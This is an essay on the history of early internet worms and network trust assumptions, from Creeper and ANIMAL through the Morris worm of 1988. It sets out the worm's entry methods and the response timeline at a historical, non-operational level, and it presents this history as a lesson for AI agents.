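# Early internet worms, the trust built into the network, and what their aftermath teaches about AI agents

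## What the early network assumed about its users

An internet worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one computer to another over a network. The best known early worm, the Morris worm of November 1988, reached thousands of machines overnight on a network that researchers had built for one another. The network's designers had expected its users to be colleagues whose names and employers were known, and who mostly wanted the system to work. Worms were the first large test of what fails when software that acts by itself enters a system made for cooperative people.

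An AI agent is an AI model that uses connected tools and chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. After 1988, governments, companies and universities tried several remedies against worms, including emergency teams, safer factory settings, rules for reporting flaws, and prosecution. Whether those remedies suit AI agents depends partly on what had gone wrong, which goes back to beliefs about users from the 1970s and early 1980s.

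### A research network and its growth

The internet began as Arpanet, an experimental network set up in 1969 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the 1970s the agency supported work on the internet protocols, a common set of rules that let separate networks pass messages to one another. Universities and other federal agencies then attached their own networks. Physicists, chemists and medical researchers used the connected networks alongside computer scientists, mostly for electronic mail, and those doing government-sponsored work generally paid nothing.

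After the Morris worm, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced how the network had grown. A network database listed about 200 hosts (computers attached to the network) in 1982. There were about 20,000 by early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989 (GAO, 1989). The number of networks rose from just over 50 in late 1983 to over 500 at the end of 1988, and an October 1988 estimate put the number of users above half a million. The University of California, Berkeley, alone had more than 2,000 hosts by then, ten times the 1982 figure for the whole network.

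No organisation managed the whole network. Each network ran its own operations centre, and each site looked after its own computers. *The Morris Worm* (Kelty, 2010) describes what people call the internet as only the effect of a great many devices following the same rules, without any structure designed beforehand.

One Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the hosts ran some version of Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Berkeley distributed its own version. On a Unix machine, some programs, called background services or daemons, run all the time and wait for requests, often from other computers. One receives mail, and another provides information about who has an account. A default is the setting a product has when it is delivered, which most owners never change. A patch is a change to software that repairs a known flaw.

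Unlike a worm, a virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. People used the terms loosely at the time, and GAO called the 1988 program a virus to follow the usage of newspapers and the public. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed the program, preferred "worm". In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) argued that whether such a program does harm is too hard to judge to be the basis for its name, whereas anyone who studies the code can see how it spreads.

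### Four assumptions

No document of the period sets out what the designers believed about users. The following list is a reconstruction from manuals, technical papers and GAO's audit:

1. Machines can vouch for people.
2. Users are known and answerable.
3. Misuse moves at human speed.
4. Owners repair their own machines.

A working part of the system rested on each of them.

Berkeley Unix had a feature called the trusted host, which let one computer rely on another to identify its users. A user with accounts on two computers could keep a list on the second one of the machines and login names it should admit without a password. When someone asked to log in from elsewhere, a background service checked that the request came through a channel reserved for system programs and looked up which computer had sent it. The login program then consulted the list. Neither program checked who was at the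 keyboard, since the other computer had supposedly done that already. The programmers knew they were relying on this, and the "Bugs" section of the May 1986 Berkeley manual page for the service, *rlogind*, says that the method "assumes the integrity of each client machine and the connecting medium". It describes this as insecure, but useful in an open environment.

An intruder who took over one computer could get into every computer that trusted it, and Spafford observed that owners often set up this trust in both directions. Intruders had gained access this way well before the Morris worm did. The feature stayed because it was convenient. One user told GAO that people disliked typing a password for a machine they already trusted, and did not want to remember a different one for each. GAO classed trusted hosts as a convenience rather than a flaw, which seems right, since the software did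 what its makers intended.

Users were known and answerable in a literal sense, because there was a directory of them. Ken Harrenstien described an online equivalent of the printed Arpanet directory in 1982, and Harrenstien, Stahl and Feinler revised the description in *NICNAME/WHOIS* (1985). The Defense Communications Agency asked everyone who could send traffic from a host on Arpanet or its military offshoot, Milnet, to register a full name, postal address, telephone number and mailbox. It also urged host operators to let their users search the entries. A manager who noticed something odd could look up the user's number and call.

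Most people, though, were only asked to register; registration was required only for those who reached Milnet through its dial-in machines. The request also covered just those two networks, while by September 1988 some 290 campus networks had joined through the National Science Foundation's newer one. A directory entry shows that a person exists, but not that they are the only one using the account.

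The belief that misuse moves at human speed is easiest to see in how Unix stored passwords. Unix deliberately let every user read the password file, which held only the result of putting each password through a one-way encryption, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. At each login the system encrypted what the user typed and compared the result with the entry in the file. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had seen secret password files fail at MIT, where a software error in the early 1960s printed the file on every terminal as people logged in. They reasoned in *Password Security* (1979) that it was better to have a file that needed no guarding.

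The time it took to guess passwords protected them. With the first version of the scheme, a PDP-11/70 minicomputer needed 1.25 milliseconds to encrypt and check one guess, so trying all of the roughly 11.9 million strings of five lower-case letters took about four hours. Six letters took 107 hours, which Morris and Thompson thought feasible for someone with access to the machine for several weekends. They therefore made the encryption slower on purpose. The new version delayed a login by about half a second, some 400 times as long as before, so the four-hour search would take more than two months. They also mixed a random number into each password, which made it impractical to encrypt a whole dictionary in advance.

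Morris and Thompson wrote that a system with many users at remote terminals has to operate in a hostile environment, and they published their method to invite attack. But their arithmetic fits an attacker with one computer and a few free weekends, and it works only if users choose their passwords well. Of 3,289 passwords that the two men collected, 86 percent were short and simple or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names, and a five-minute dictionary search found about a third of them. Spafford later pointed out that faster machines speed up guessing, and that dividing the work among several processors speeds it up further. A worm can divide the work this way because it gains another processor with every machine it enters.

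Owners repaired their own hosts because nobody else had the job. Early on, the sites that owned the hosts became responsible for securing them, in the belief that each site could best decide how much security it needed. DARPA saw its task as research and did not want to run a service. The systems managers at the sites were supposed to control passwords, keep track of software versions, install patches and watch for intruders. Many were researchers who did this part-time, which took time from their own work. GAO heard of managers who delayed installing new versions for fear of new errors, and of sites that did not know who their managers were.

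The arrangement also assumed that owners could repair their machines. Berkeley generally supplied its Unix with the source code, the program text that an experienced manager could read and correct. Most other makers withheld theirs, so their customers had to wait for a patch or for the next release, which could take six to nine months.

### Warnings from insiders

People inside the community had pointed to much of this long before 1988. Bob Metcalfe, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a one-page memo for the Requests for Comments, the series in which the network's engineers circulated ideas and standards. *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973) gave three reasons why Arpanet was open to intruders. First, sites were used to protecting computers by controlling who could get near them, and they tolerated passwords such as a user's first name. Second,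 the dial-in machines that connected terminals to the network asked for no identification, and their telephone numbers had spread far beyond the intended audience. Third, some people still enjoyed breaking into systems, even though everyone knew how easy it was. The memo also reported that in recent weeks intruders had crashed at least two major hosts under suspicious circumstances, and that two high school students in Los Angeles had got hold of a privileged password on a third. The belief that users were known and answerable was therefore already doubtful in 1973, nine years before the count of 200 hosts.

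Dennis Ritchie, who created Unix with Thompson, wrote just as bluntly in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977) that the operating system was not developed with security, "in any realistic sense, in mind". He thought the same was true of most systems.

The fullest warning came in 1984 from F. T. Grampp and Robert Morris, whose son would write the 1988 worm. Their paper, "UNIX Operating System Security", is reprinted in AT&T Bell Laboratories' *UNIX System Readings and Applications Volume II* (1987). They wrote that open systems of this kind "cannot ever be made secure in any strong sense", but they did not conclude that anyone should close them. They argued that it is easy to secure a computer by cutting off its telephone lines, putting it in a shielded room and posting a guard at the door, and some sites with classified work did just that. But the designers of Unix wanted users to be able to write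 and share programs and reach thousands of other systems, and they mostly chose ease of use when it conflicted with security.

Grampp and Morris treated security as a matter of degree. A family keeps its silver in a cabinet in a locked house. A bank vault would be safer, but the silver would be harder to use, so the family accepts some risk. Grampp and Morris were annoyed that most Unix systems fell well short of even this standard. Administrators did not want weaknesses publicized, but intruders knew about them anyway, and much of value was left unprotected. In experiments on more than a hundred password files, a few obvious guesses per account, which took minutes of computer time, found between 8 and 30 percent of the passwords wherever users and managers had paid no attention to security.

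The comparison with silver fits a single house better than a network, where a careless owner also exposes other people's machines. Grampp and Morris saw that an intruder on a neglected machine could collect the passwords of people who connected from there to a well-kept one. Where a group of machines gave each other easier access, an outsider could pose as one of the group, and the machine receiving the call could not check. At Bell Laboratories they rewrote the main file-copying program so that it could do less. Otherwise they relied on teaching users to avoid connections to or from machines they did not trust, which they likened to parents warning children about rides with strangers. That is good advice for one user, but it gives little help to a site that depends on hundreds of others, and nobody on the network had the authority to make careless sites improve.

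Fifteen months before the worm, Henry Spencer (1987) of the University of Toronto recommended the paper on RISKS, an online forum about the hazards of computing.

### What ranked above security

If the weaknesses were no secret, the reason they stayed must lie largely in what the designers wanted more. David Clark of MIT, who took part in the design, wrote down the priorities in the year of the worm. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, gives seven goals, in order of importance, beneath the general aim of connecting existing networks:

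1. Communication continues when networks, or the gateways that join them, fail.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. It is possible to account for the resources that people use.

Clark wrote that a different order of goals would have led to an entirely different network. Survival came first and accounting last because the network had to work in a military setting. In wartime, people want to deploy whatever capacity they can find, and care less about who used how much. A commercial builder would have put accounting near the top and survival near the bottom. Accounting for use is narrower than making users answer for what they do, but poor records of who used what make it hard to find a culprit.

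Security is not among the seven goals. Clark noted this in 2013, when he reissued the paper with a commentary. He found it somewhat odd in retrospect that the word never came up, and he observed that even the passage on surviving failures gave no hint that someone might cause them on purpose. His list of requirements for a future internet, from about 2008, begins with security.

The goals that made the list brought large benefits. A campus could join with little effort and keep the technology it had. A DARPA official told GAO that decentralisation gave the network the flexibility it needed to keep growing. Colleagues thousands of miles apart exchanged results daily, and researchers could reach distant supercomputers that did in weeks what took years on an ordinary machine. Classified systems stayed physically separate, which limited what an intruder on the open network could reach. Stricter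 checks on every host would have meant more work for part-time managers, and might well have kept some sites off the network. Even after the worm, GAO knew of no technical fix that would remove all the weaknesses and preserve the access researchers valued.

The four assumptions were a sensible tradeoff for a network of a few hundred machines. But the number of hosts grew three-hundredfold in about seven years, while much of the software stayed the same. Unix also spread beyond the laboratories. NIST, the US standards institute, described universities that used it for class assignments students were not supposed to copy from each other, businesses that ran their payroll on it, and government offices that used it for sensitive work.

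Of the four beliefs, the one about speed had drawn the least criticism. The intruders in Metcalfe's memo are people who dial in, and those in Grampp and Morris's paper are people who use programs to break in. The paper mentions viruses only once, in a remark about compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Someone could infect a compiler so that it altered whatever it compiled and left no visible trace. Grampp and Morris expected such attacks to be rare because they took much more skill and effort than the other tricks.

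## Self-moving programs and human intruders before November 1988

Programs that moved between computers by themselves had already existed for more than ten years when Grampp and Morris published their paper in 1984. People wrote the early ones to try out an idea or save themselves work, and most of those who came across the programs saw them that way. Intruders in this period mostly broke in by hand.

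### Creeper and ANIMAL

In the early 1970s Bob Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a company that did much of the work on Arpanet, wrote Creeper, a program for computers running the Tenex operating system. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another Tenex machine, move there with its files and carry on. It used one machine at a time. Ray Tomlinson, better known for inventing network email, then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. He also wrote Reaper, which travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

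In a 2014 interview, which OSnews republished in 2016 as *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson described Creeper as a demonstration of a system that Thomas had a contract to build. The system would let a program move to a less busy computer, perhaps one on the West Coast where it was still early morning, or to the computer that held the data it needed. Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, and their operators had agreed to install the system. Thomas and Tomlinson ran Creeper a few times, mostly on their own computers, and Tomlinson said it caused no problems. Later writers often call it the first computer virus. In a different version of the story, popular in the 1980s, a mischievous programmer released it in a company's laboratory, where it crowded out useful work until Reaper destroyed it.

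Tomlinson was recalling events from some forty years earlier, but Shoch and Hupp also call Creeper a demonstration, and they wrote only about a decade after the events, with help from Arpanet veterans. Creeper didn't test any of the four assumptions, because everyone involved knew everyone else. Tomlinson did see that a copying program with a bug might fail to detect that it had already visited a host and keep copying itself forever, and he said this possibility led to Reaper. Reaper could check every host because there were only about 28.

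ANIMAL spread much further, and without anyone's consent. John Walker, who worked for a large engineering company that used a Univac mainframe, wrote it in 1974 as a guessing game in which the computer asks questions to work out which animal the player has in mind. Users at other Univac sites kept requesting copies, and Walker explains in *The Animal Episode* that he was tired of mailing tapes. In January 1975 he added a routine called PERVADE. While the player answered questions, PERVADE looked through every directory the player had access to and put an up-to-date copy of the game wherever one was missing.

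Some of those directories belonged to several users, who played the game and so spread it to their own directories. Eventually someone with special privileges played it, and PERVADE put a copy in the system library, where everyone could run it. Tapes carried it from San Francisco to another of the company's machines near Washington in about a week, and to numerous Univac installations within a month or so. Several people told Walker that they had received it on Univac's own software tapes, though he never confirmed this. On the Washington machine, a little-known feature ran whichever program had most recently arrived in a directory, so engineers who tried to start a thermal design program got ANIMAL instead.

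The operating system let a program do whatever the person running it was allowed to do, and the players were allowed to copy files, so PERVADE did not need to exploit a flaw. The system could identify whose account was running the game, but it had no way to tell whether that person wanted the copies. This exposed a weakness in trusting machines to vouch for people, even when no password had been stolen. Walker later called the method a Trojan horse, a program that does something the user wants as cover for something the user has not asked for. ANIMAL was not strictly a worm, because it spread only when somebody played it.

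The spread stopped by accident in 1976, when Univac released a new version of the operating system that stored its list of files differently. Walker had written PERVADE to copy nothing unless it could confirm that copying would do no damage, and since it could not interpret the new list, it did nothing. The popular story that a second program hunted down the copies and then deleted itself is false. Some of Walker's colleagues had proposed such a program, but he had pointed out that a single copy surviving on an old tape could start the spread again.

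Walker had hoped ANIMAL would make people think about what a less friendly author could do. The managers of the affected systems reacted with what he calls "benign amusement", and almost none of them understood the point.

### The worms at Xerox

The first programs called worms ran at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Spafford traces the name to the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of which ran memory tests overnight. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the machines together as one large computer.

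Each of their worms was a single computation spread over several machines, with a part called a segment on each. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the rest selected a segment to find a replacement. That segment queried the machines on the network in order until an idle one replied, then asked it to restart and load a copy of the worm. By design, nobody could take over an Alto through the network while it was running something else, and a user who wanted a machine back only had to restart it.

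The worms did useful things. One put a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another was an alarm clock that telephoned people. A third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines, which would have been very tedious to set up by hand. The worms depended on the goodwill of the other users, who sometimes left disks in idle machines. Writing on those disks would have been "a profoundly antisocial act", so Shoch and Hupp left out the software that could do it.

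One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test how well it maintained itself. In the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. When someone restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly, the worm took it over, and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly, which kept the worm short of segments and searching for more. They could not tell which machines still held working segments, and some of the computers were behind locked doors.

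They had prepared for something like this, out of what they describe as an ill-formed but real concern, by building an emergency stop into every worm. From a separate program, they sent a special message over the network to halt all the worms, and every worm stopped. 100 dead machines remained around the building. A crashed Alto could not use the network, so each one had to be restarted in person.

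Shoch and Hupp later found other ways a worm could grow too large. If someone unplugged the equipment joining two halves of the network, for example, a worm with one segment on each side would become two worms, because each segment would lose contact with the other and search for a replacement. They made the segments exchange more information and wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set limit. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

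The incident is the earliest of these cases in which a program did damage faster than people could respond. No misuse was involved, and the stop command worked under very favourable conditions: the programmers had planned it in advance, every copy was built to respond to it, and one organisation owned all the machines.

### The Christmas greeting of 1987

In mid-December 1987 a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on an IBM terminal and mailed it to some friends. *Christmas in March?* (Bradner, 1999) describes a hidden feature that looked for the user's file of mail addresses and sent a copy of the program to the people in it. The program spread widely on IBM's internal mail network on 11 December. Recipients set it off by typing the word "Christmas", an IBM spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times (*Does Your Computer Have a Virus?*, January 1988). It clogged university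 and company networks worldwide, according to *Merry Christma* (Capek, Chess and White, 2003).

The greeting needed no stolen password or special privileges. It usually came from someone who had the recipient's address on file, often a colleague, so recipients had good reason to run it. Each copy spread only when a person ran it, but one person typing one word could produce dozens of new copies, and the growing volume of mail overloaded the networks.

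People disagreed about what to call it. An editorial note in RISKS Digest (1988) classed it as a Trojan horse with a virus inside, while Capek and colleagues call it a worm. Under the definitions used here it is not a worm, because it could not run on its own. Many people at the time were somewhat reassured that it ran only on a type of IBM system that was rare on the internet. Ross Patterson gave this reason on 21 December 1987, in a message later quoted on the Cypherpunks mailing list, when he answered "Not to this one" to the question of whether the internet was similarly vulnerable. But he saw no reason why someone could not write something similar.

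### An intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory

By then a man had been breaking into computers on the internet for more than a year. In August 1986 the accounts at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California that did no classified work, failed to balance because someone had added a user without a billing address. Accounting for use was last on Clark's list of goals for the internet, but at Berkeley it revealed an intruder. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer by training, and his colleagues let the man continue and printed everything he typed, using equipment attached to the incoming lines, where he could not detect it.

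He used the laboratory mainly as a stepping stone. Over ten months they watched him try about 450 computers, most of them at military sites and defence contractors, and get into more than 30. About half of the 450 were unavailable when he called. He tried obvious account names and simple passwords on the remaining 220, and 82 percent of these attempts failed because the name or password was wrong. About 5 percent succeeded, and 2 percent gave him a system manager's full powers.

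Stoll concluded that about 5 percent of internet computers were "grossly insecure against trivial attacks". He thought the true figure was probably higher, since military machines ought to be better protected than most. The estimate is rough, because one intruder looking for military information chose the sample. Stoll also does not reconcile it with the total of more than 30 break-ins, since 5 percent of 220 is only 11. But the intruder had other ways in. He searched people's files and mail for passwords to other systems, and he used well-publicised flaws that many sites had not repaired. He also copied encrypted password files to his own computer, tried dictionary words against them, and came back within a week with passwords that worked. At Stoll's own laboratory, a dictionary program broke 20 percent of the users' passwords.

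Many of the easy entries came through default accounts, which manufacturers created with standard names and passwords. Manufacturers expected installers to disable these accounts, but installers often did not bother, so system managers inherited accounts that still worked. Stoll thought that manufacturers had little reason to change, since customers chose computers for what they could do. Owners were inattentive too. Of all the sites that the intruder tried, only five contacted the laboratory to report an attempted break-in. On one system he hid programs that gave him a manager's powers, and he used them almost a year later, after the owners had patched the flaw that first let him in.

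Catching him took nearly a year, and was possible because he worked slowly enough for the staff to respond while he was connected. He connected for a few minutes at a time, most often around noon Pacific time. An alarm on the incoming lines set off a pager, and Stoll recalls getting out of bed and logging in within two minutes when the intruder connected at 4 a.m. If the intruder seemed about to take something sensitive, the staff could add noise to the line to imitate a bad connection. Tracing his telephone call to a building in Germany required a longer session, so they invented files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. He spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians finished the trace.

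The intruder attacked 450 computers in ten months, or about one and a half a day. That was slow enough for a small group to follow him, warn the sites he was attacking and cut him off if he became dangerous. Even so, he got into a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll believed that the group had only narrowly prevented serious injury to a patient. ANIMAL and the Christmas greeting relied on the same trust as the intruder and spread far faster, but the people who wrote them were not trying to break in or steal anything.

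### Why the warnings changed little

Stoll's laboratory had assumed that the manufacturers' standard protections were enough because it thought nobody would be interested in its work. Its research was public, and many scientists felt that security would only slow them down. After the trace, the laboratory could be certain its systems were clean only if it rebuilt everything from source code, changed every password overnight and rechecked every user. This was impractical with more than a thousand users, so the laboratory settled for expiring passwords, deleting old accounts and continuing to monitor its systems.

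Stoll had trouble finding anyone outside the laboratory whose job it was to act. He dealt with police forces, intelligence agencies and telephone companies in two countries, and a common answer was that the problem was interesting but "not our bailiwick". Police took little interest until someone could put a figure on the loss. New criminal laws helped, and the FBI became more active as they took effect, but they dealt with people who broke in and did nothing to get flaws repaired. Secrecy about flaws, a lack of channels for spreading news of them, and thousands of computers with no administrator also hindered repairs. In May 1988 Stoll called for a central clearinghouse to collect reports, judge their importance and send out reliable fixes. When the Morris worm arrived that November, the internet still had no central point for dealing with security, as GAO later found.

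People also had other reasons to dismiss these programs. By the mid-1980s, Creeper and ANIMAL had become folklore, with invented laboratories and endings. Fred Cohen, who introduced "computer virus" as a technical term, had warned about viruses at a conference in 1984, but in early 1988 The New York Times' *Computer Systems Under Siege* could report actual infections only from the previous nine months. That January, a *Los Angeles Times* headline described experts debating whether such attacks were a threat or urban mythology. In 2022, a writer for the security company Sophos thought that the Christmas program should have served as a warning but that people had thought it was a one-time event.

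The warning in these cases is easier to see in hindsight, because each came with a sensible reason not to worry at the time. The Xerox worms ran only on machines that accepted them, the Christmas greeting ran only if someone typed a word, and the intruder at Berkeley could attack only as many computers as one man had time for. Acting on the danger also had real drawbacks. Funding agencies had already cut some international links because of break-ins, and Stoll, who understood the case for locks and barriers, wrote that he would rather see networks "built on honesty and trust".

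GAO considered the Morris worm the first program to spread on its own over networks to vulnerable computers. Spafford wrote that the scope of the break-ins surprised almost everyone.

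## The Morris worm, November 1988

Shortly after 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, 2 November 1988, a program started copying itself from computer to computer at Cornell University. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student there and the son of Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories, had written it. Within six hours it was running on machines from Stanford to Maryland. Earlier programs that moved between computers had depended on some kind of consent, but the Morris worm broke into the machines it infected.

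It is uncertain where Morris released the worm. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, members of the MIT team that analyzed it, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that Cornell's mail logs show someone testing one of the worm's methods from 19 October. The logs then show a launch at 5:01:59 p.m. on 2 November and a second infected Cornell machine by 5:04. But Clifford Stoll, who had moved to Harvard by then, believed the worm had started at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Spafford writes in his 2003 retrospective, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, that the Cornell run may have been a last test.

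### Four ways in

The worm came in two parts. A starter program of 99 lines arrived first, and the target machine compiled it. The starter then connected back to the machine it had come from and fetched the main program, which had one version for Sun-3 workstations and another for VAX minicomputers. The main program collected the names of other computers from files on the machine, such as lists of trusted hosts and users' mail-forwarding instructions, and tried to get the starter onto each of them. It had four ways to do this, and each relied on one of the beliefs the network's designers had held about users.

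The first was a test feature in *sendmail*, the program that delivered mail on most machines with Berkeley Unix. In test mode, a remote user could address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. Testers found this useful because sendmail was hard to set up. Spafford recalled stories of administrators who would rewrite parts of the operating system but would not willingly touch sendmail. Many manufacturers and administrators left the test feature switched on. Eichin and Rochlis found that several people had told Berkeley about this default years before, but both Berkeley's next release and Sun's still had it. Project Athena, MIT's campus computing system, had deliberately switched it off, but sites without the source code were unlikely to manage that. The system relied on owners to repair their own machines, and most of them did not know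 that this needed repair.

The second was *finger*, a service that gave out a user's full name, telephone number and similar details to anyone who asked. It read each request into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the request would fit. The worm sent one that was too long, and the excess overwrote part of the service's working memory and gave the worm control. The fault lay in a library routine that programmers should not have needed after 1979. Experienced programmers knew it was dangerous, but many still used it. Finger existed to help colleagues find one another, and a colleague had no reason to send it an overlong request. This ordinary programming mistake was therefore easy to leave in place on a network whose users were supposed to be known and answerable.

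The worm's third way in was guessing passwords. It read the public file of encrypted passwords and tested guesses against it. For each account it tried no password, then variations on the user's names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the 24,474 words of the machine's spelling dictionary. The worm carried a faster version of the encryption that Morris's father and Ken Thompson had deliberately slowed down, and it worked through the night on every machine it had entered. Some sites told Spafford that this kind of guessing quickly broke more than half of their passwords. The guesses left no trace in the security logs, because the worm made the comparisons itself instead of trying to log in. When it found a password, it tried it on that user's accounts elsewhere. Eichin and Rochlis said the readable file violated the rule of least privilege, which is to give a user or program only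 the access its task needs. Ordinary programs had no use for everyone's encrypted passwords.

The worm's fourth way in was through trusted hosts. If a user's account on one machine could enter another machine without a password, so could a worm running under that account, with no need for a software flaw or a guessed password. Eichin and Rochlis pointed out that this trust left the account open all the time instead of only when its owner was at work. At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password, and from there it infected every host in the centre. The staff could not get rid of it because their machines kept reinfecting one another.

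### Why it ran out of control

Morris had tried to keep machines from filling up with copies of the worm. A newly arrived copy checked for another already running there. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. But one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and kept running. Spafford thought this might have been a precaution against defenders running a fake copy to make real ones quit.

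Suppose that 70 copies arrive, one after another, at a machine where the worm is already running, and that the check works perfectly. On average, 70 × 1/7 = 10 of them skip the check and stay. The other 60 don't change the number of copies running, because each time either the newcomer or the resident copy quits. The machine ends up with about ten extra copies, each using processor time to guess passwords and attack other machines.

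Seven arrivals would leave only one extra copy, which few people would notice. But the worm arrived far more often than that. One computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that the worm spread much faster than its author had expected, so Morris, too, seems to have misjudged how fast a self-copying program could spread.

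Spafford and the MIT team agree about the rule but give it different weight. In *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), Spafford wrote that the rule "contributed to the load" on infected machines, but in later papers he called it the likely primary cause. He also found a fault in the worm's main loop. A copy that failed to infect a machine farther away turned to the local network, and with several copies running on each machine, this could make their number grow exponentially.

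Eichin and Rochlis put more of the blame on the check itself, which they studied by running that part of the program on a test machine as well as by reading the code. They found three situations in which it failed:

- Several copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another. None found a copy already listening, so all of them tried to become the listener. One succeeded, and no later check could reach the others.
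- Several copies arrived together at a machine that already had a listener. If the first newcomer won the draw, the listener closed its connections to the rest, and they carried on.
- The machine was so busy that the two copies did not finish their exchange in time. The newcomer then carried on as if it were alone.

A copy that lost the draw quit only after it had finished listing machines and users to attack, tried the obvious passwords, and tested ten words from its list against every account. Spafford described this delay too, and in 2003 he mentioned that the check could fail on busy machines.

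The figure of ten extra copies is therefore closer to a minimum. Nobody measured how many came from the one-in-seven rule and how many from the faulty check, but the two probably made each other worse. The rule would have added copies even on a quiet machine. As the machine slowed, the check would have failed more often, which let more copies stay and slowed it further. The gateway machine that connected the University of Utah campus to the wider network normally had fewer than 10 processes waiting to run. Within about an hour of infection, it had 100.

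### Wednesday night to Friday evening

Most of the times below come from Spafford's chronology, which he put together from mail, postings and other people's notes. He warned that some of the times are approximate because machines crashed and clocks were inaccurate.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed. 9:00 p.m. | People at Stanford discover the worm |
| 10:04 p.m. | The worm enters Berkeley's gateway, and two staff members soon notice the unusual load |
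| 11:40 p.m. | Berkeley identifies sendmail and trusted hosts as ways in |
| Thu. 12:21 a.m. | The worm infects Princeton's main computer, which crashes |
| 2:38 a.m. | Peter Yee writes to a network mailing list: "We are under attack" |
| 3:34 a.m. | An anonymous message gives advice on stopping the worm |
| 5:54 a.m. | Keith Bostic of Berkeley mails out a first patch and interim advice |
| 11:30 a.m. | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between Arpanet and Milnet |
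| 2:50 p.m. | Purdue finds that the worm has reinfected patched machines |
| 7:19 p.m. | Bostic sends patches for sendmail and finger |
| 9:20 p.m. | Purdue announces a simple remedy |
| Fri. 5:00 a.m. | MIT finishes reconstructing the worm's source code, four hours before Berkeley |
| Evening | Most sites are free of the worm |

Many people did not realise at first that they were under attack. Pascal Chesnais of MIT's Media Laboratory saw strange processes after 10 p.m. and thought a local program had run out of control. His group stopped them, went out for dinner and ice cream, and only then worked out what they were dealing with. At 7:30 a.m., Purdue's machines were too overloaded for Spafford to read his mail, which included Bostic's warning. He assumed that an old hardware problem had come back and asked for a restart.

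Berkeley's interim steps were a patch for sendmail and advice to rename the compiler. Renaming it inconvenienced users but worked against all four of the worm's methods of entry, because the worm needed the compiler to build itself on each new machine. Spafford writes in his summary that Berkeley had developed these steps by 5 a.m., but his chronology puts the message at 5:54, and the MIT team recorded 5:58. Either way, Berkeley published a way to stop the worm less than eight hours after noticing it.

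Purdue's remedy was simpler still. An administrator could stop the worm from installing itself by creating an empty directory with the name the worm used for its program file. The Purdue staff thought of this at a 4 p.m. meeting on Thursday and tested it repeatedly before announcing it. Spafford's first report put the discovery at about 7 p.m., but his later ones put it at about 9 p.m.

According to Spafford's summaries, Berkeley's full patches were also out by about 9 p.m., but the set that Bostic sent at 7:19 arrived damaged, and many sites had to wait until Friday. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* records another posting from Bostic at 10:18 p.m. So good remedies existed by late Thursday evening, but many administrators did not have them yet.

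The sendmail patch gave people false confidence, since it closed only one of the four ways in. Purdue discovered on Thursday afternoon that the patch was not enough by itself. Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than twelve hours, but nobody had publicised it. Several groups also worked out the attack on finger separately. Edward Wang of Berkeley did so at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. Two programmers at Purdue did so at 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. An hour later Bill Sommerfeld of MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley. The first full description to reach Spafford's mailing list came from the University of Rochester at 7:37 p.m.

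At 3:34 a.m., Andy Sudduth, a Harvard researcher whom Morris had telephoned, wrote an anonymous message that could have given everyone fighting the worm the answer before dawn. It advised administrators to stop or repair finger, switch off sendmail's test feature, and stop the service through which the worm used guessed passwords. It ended "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax." The steps covered three of the worm's four ways in, leaving only trusted hosts open. Nobody else had yet identified finger as a way in.

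The message did almost no good, because it got stuck on a major mail-forwarding machine that was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, plus another 6 before the message reached Project Athena. But the routing record they printed shows it leaving Brown University at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday and arriving at Athena at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, a little over 50 hours later. They seem to have subtracted the clock times and overlooked the dates and time zones. By Saturday most sites had got rid of the worm.

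Other news also travelled slowly, because many sites switched off their mail or disconnected from the network entirely when they learned that the worm spread through sendmail. The Media Laboratory posted a notice at 3:10 a.m. that it would refuse outside mail until somebody found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

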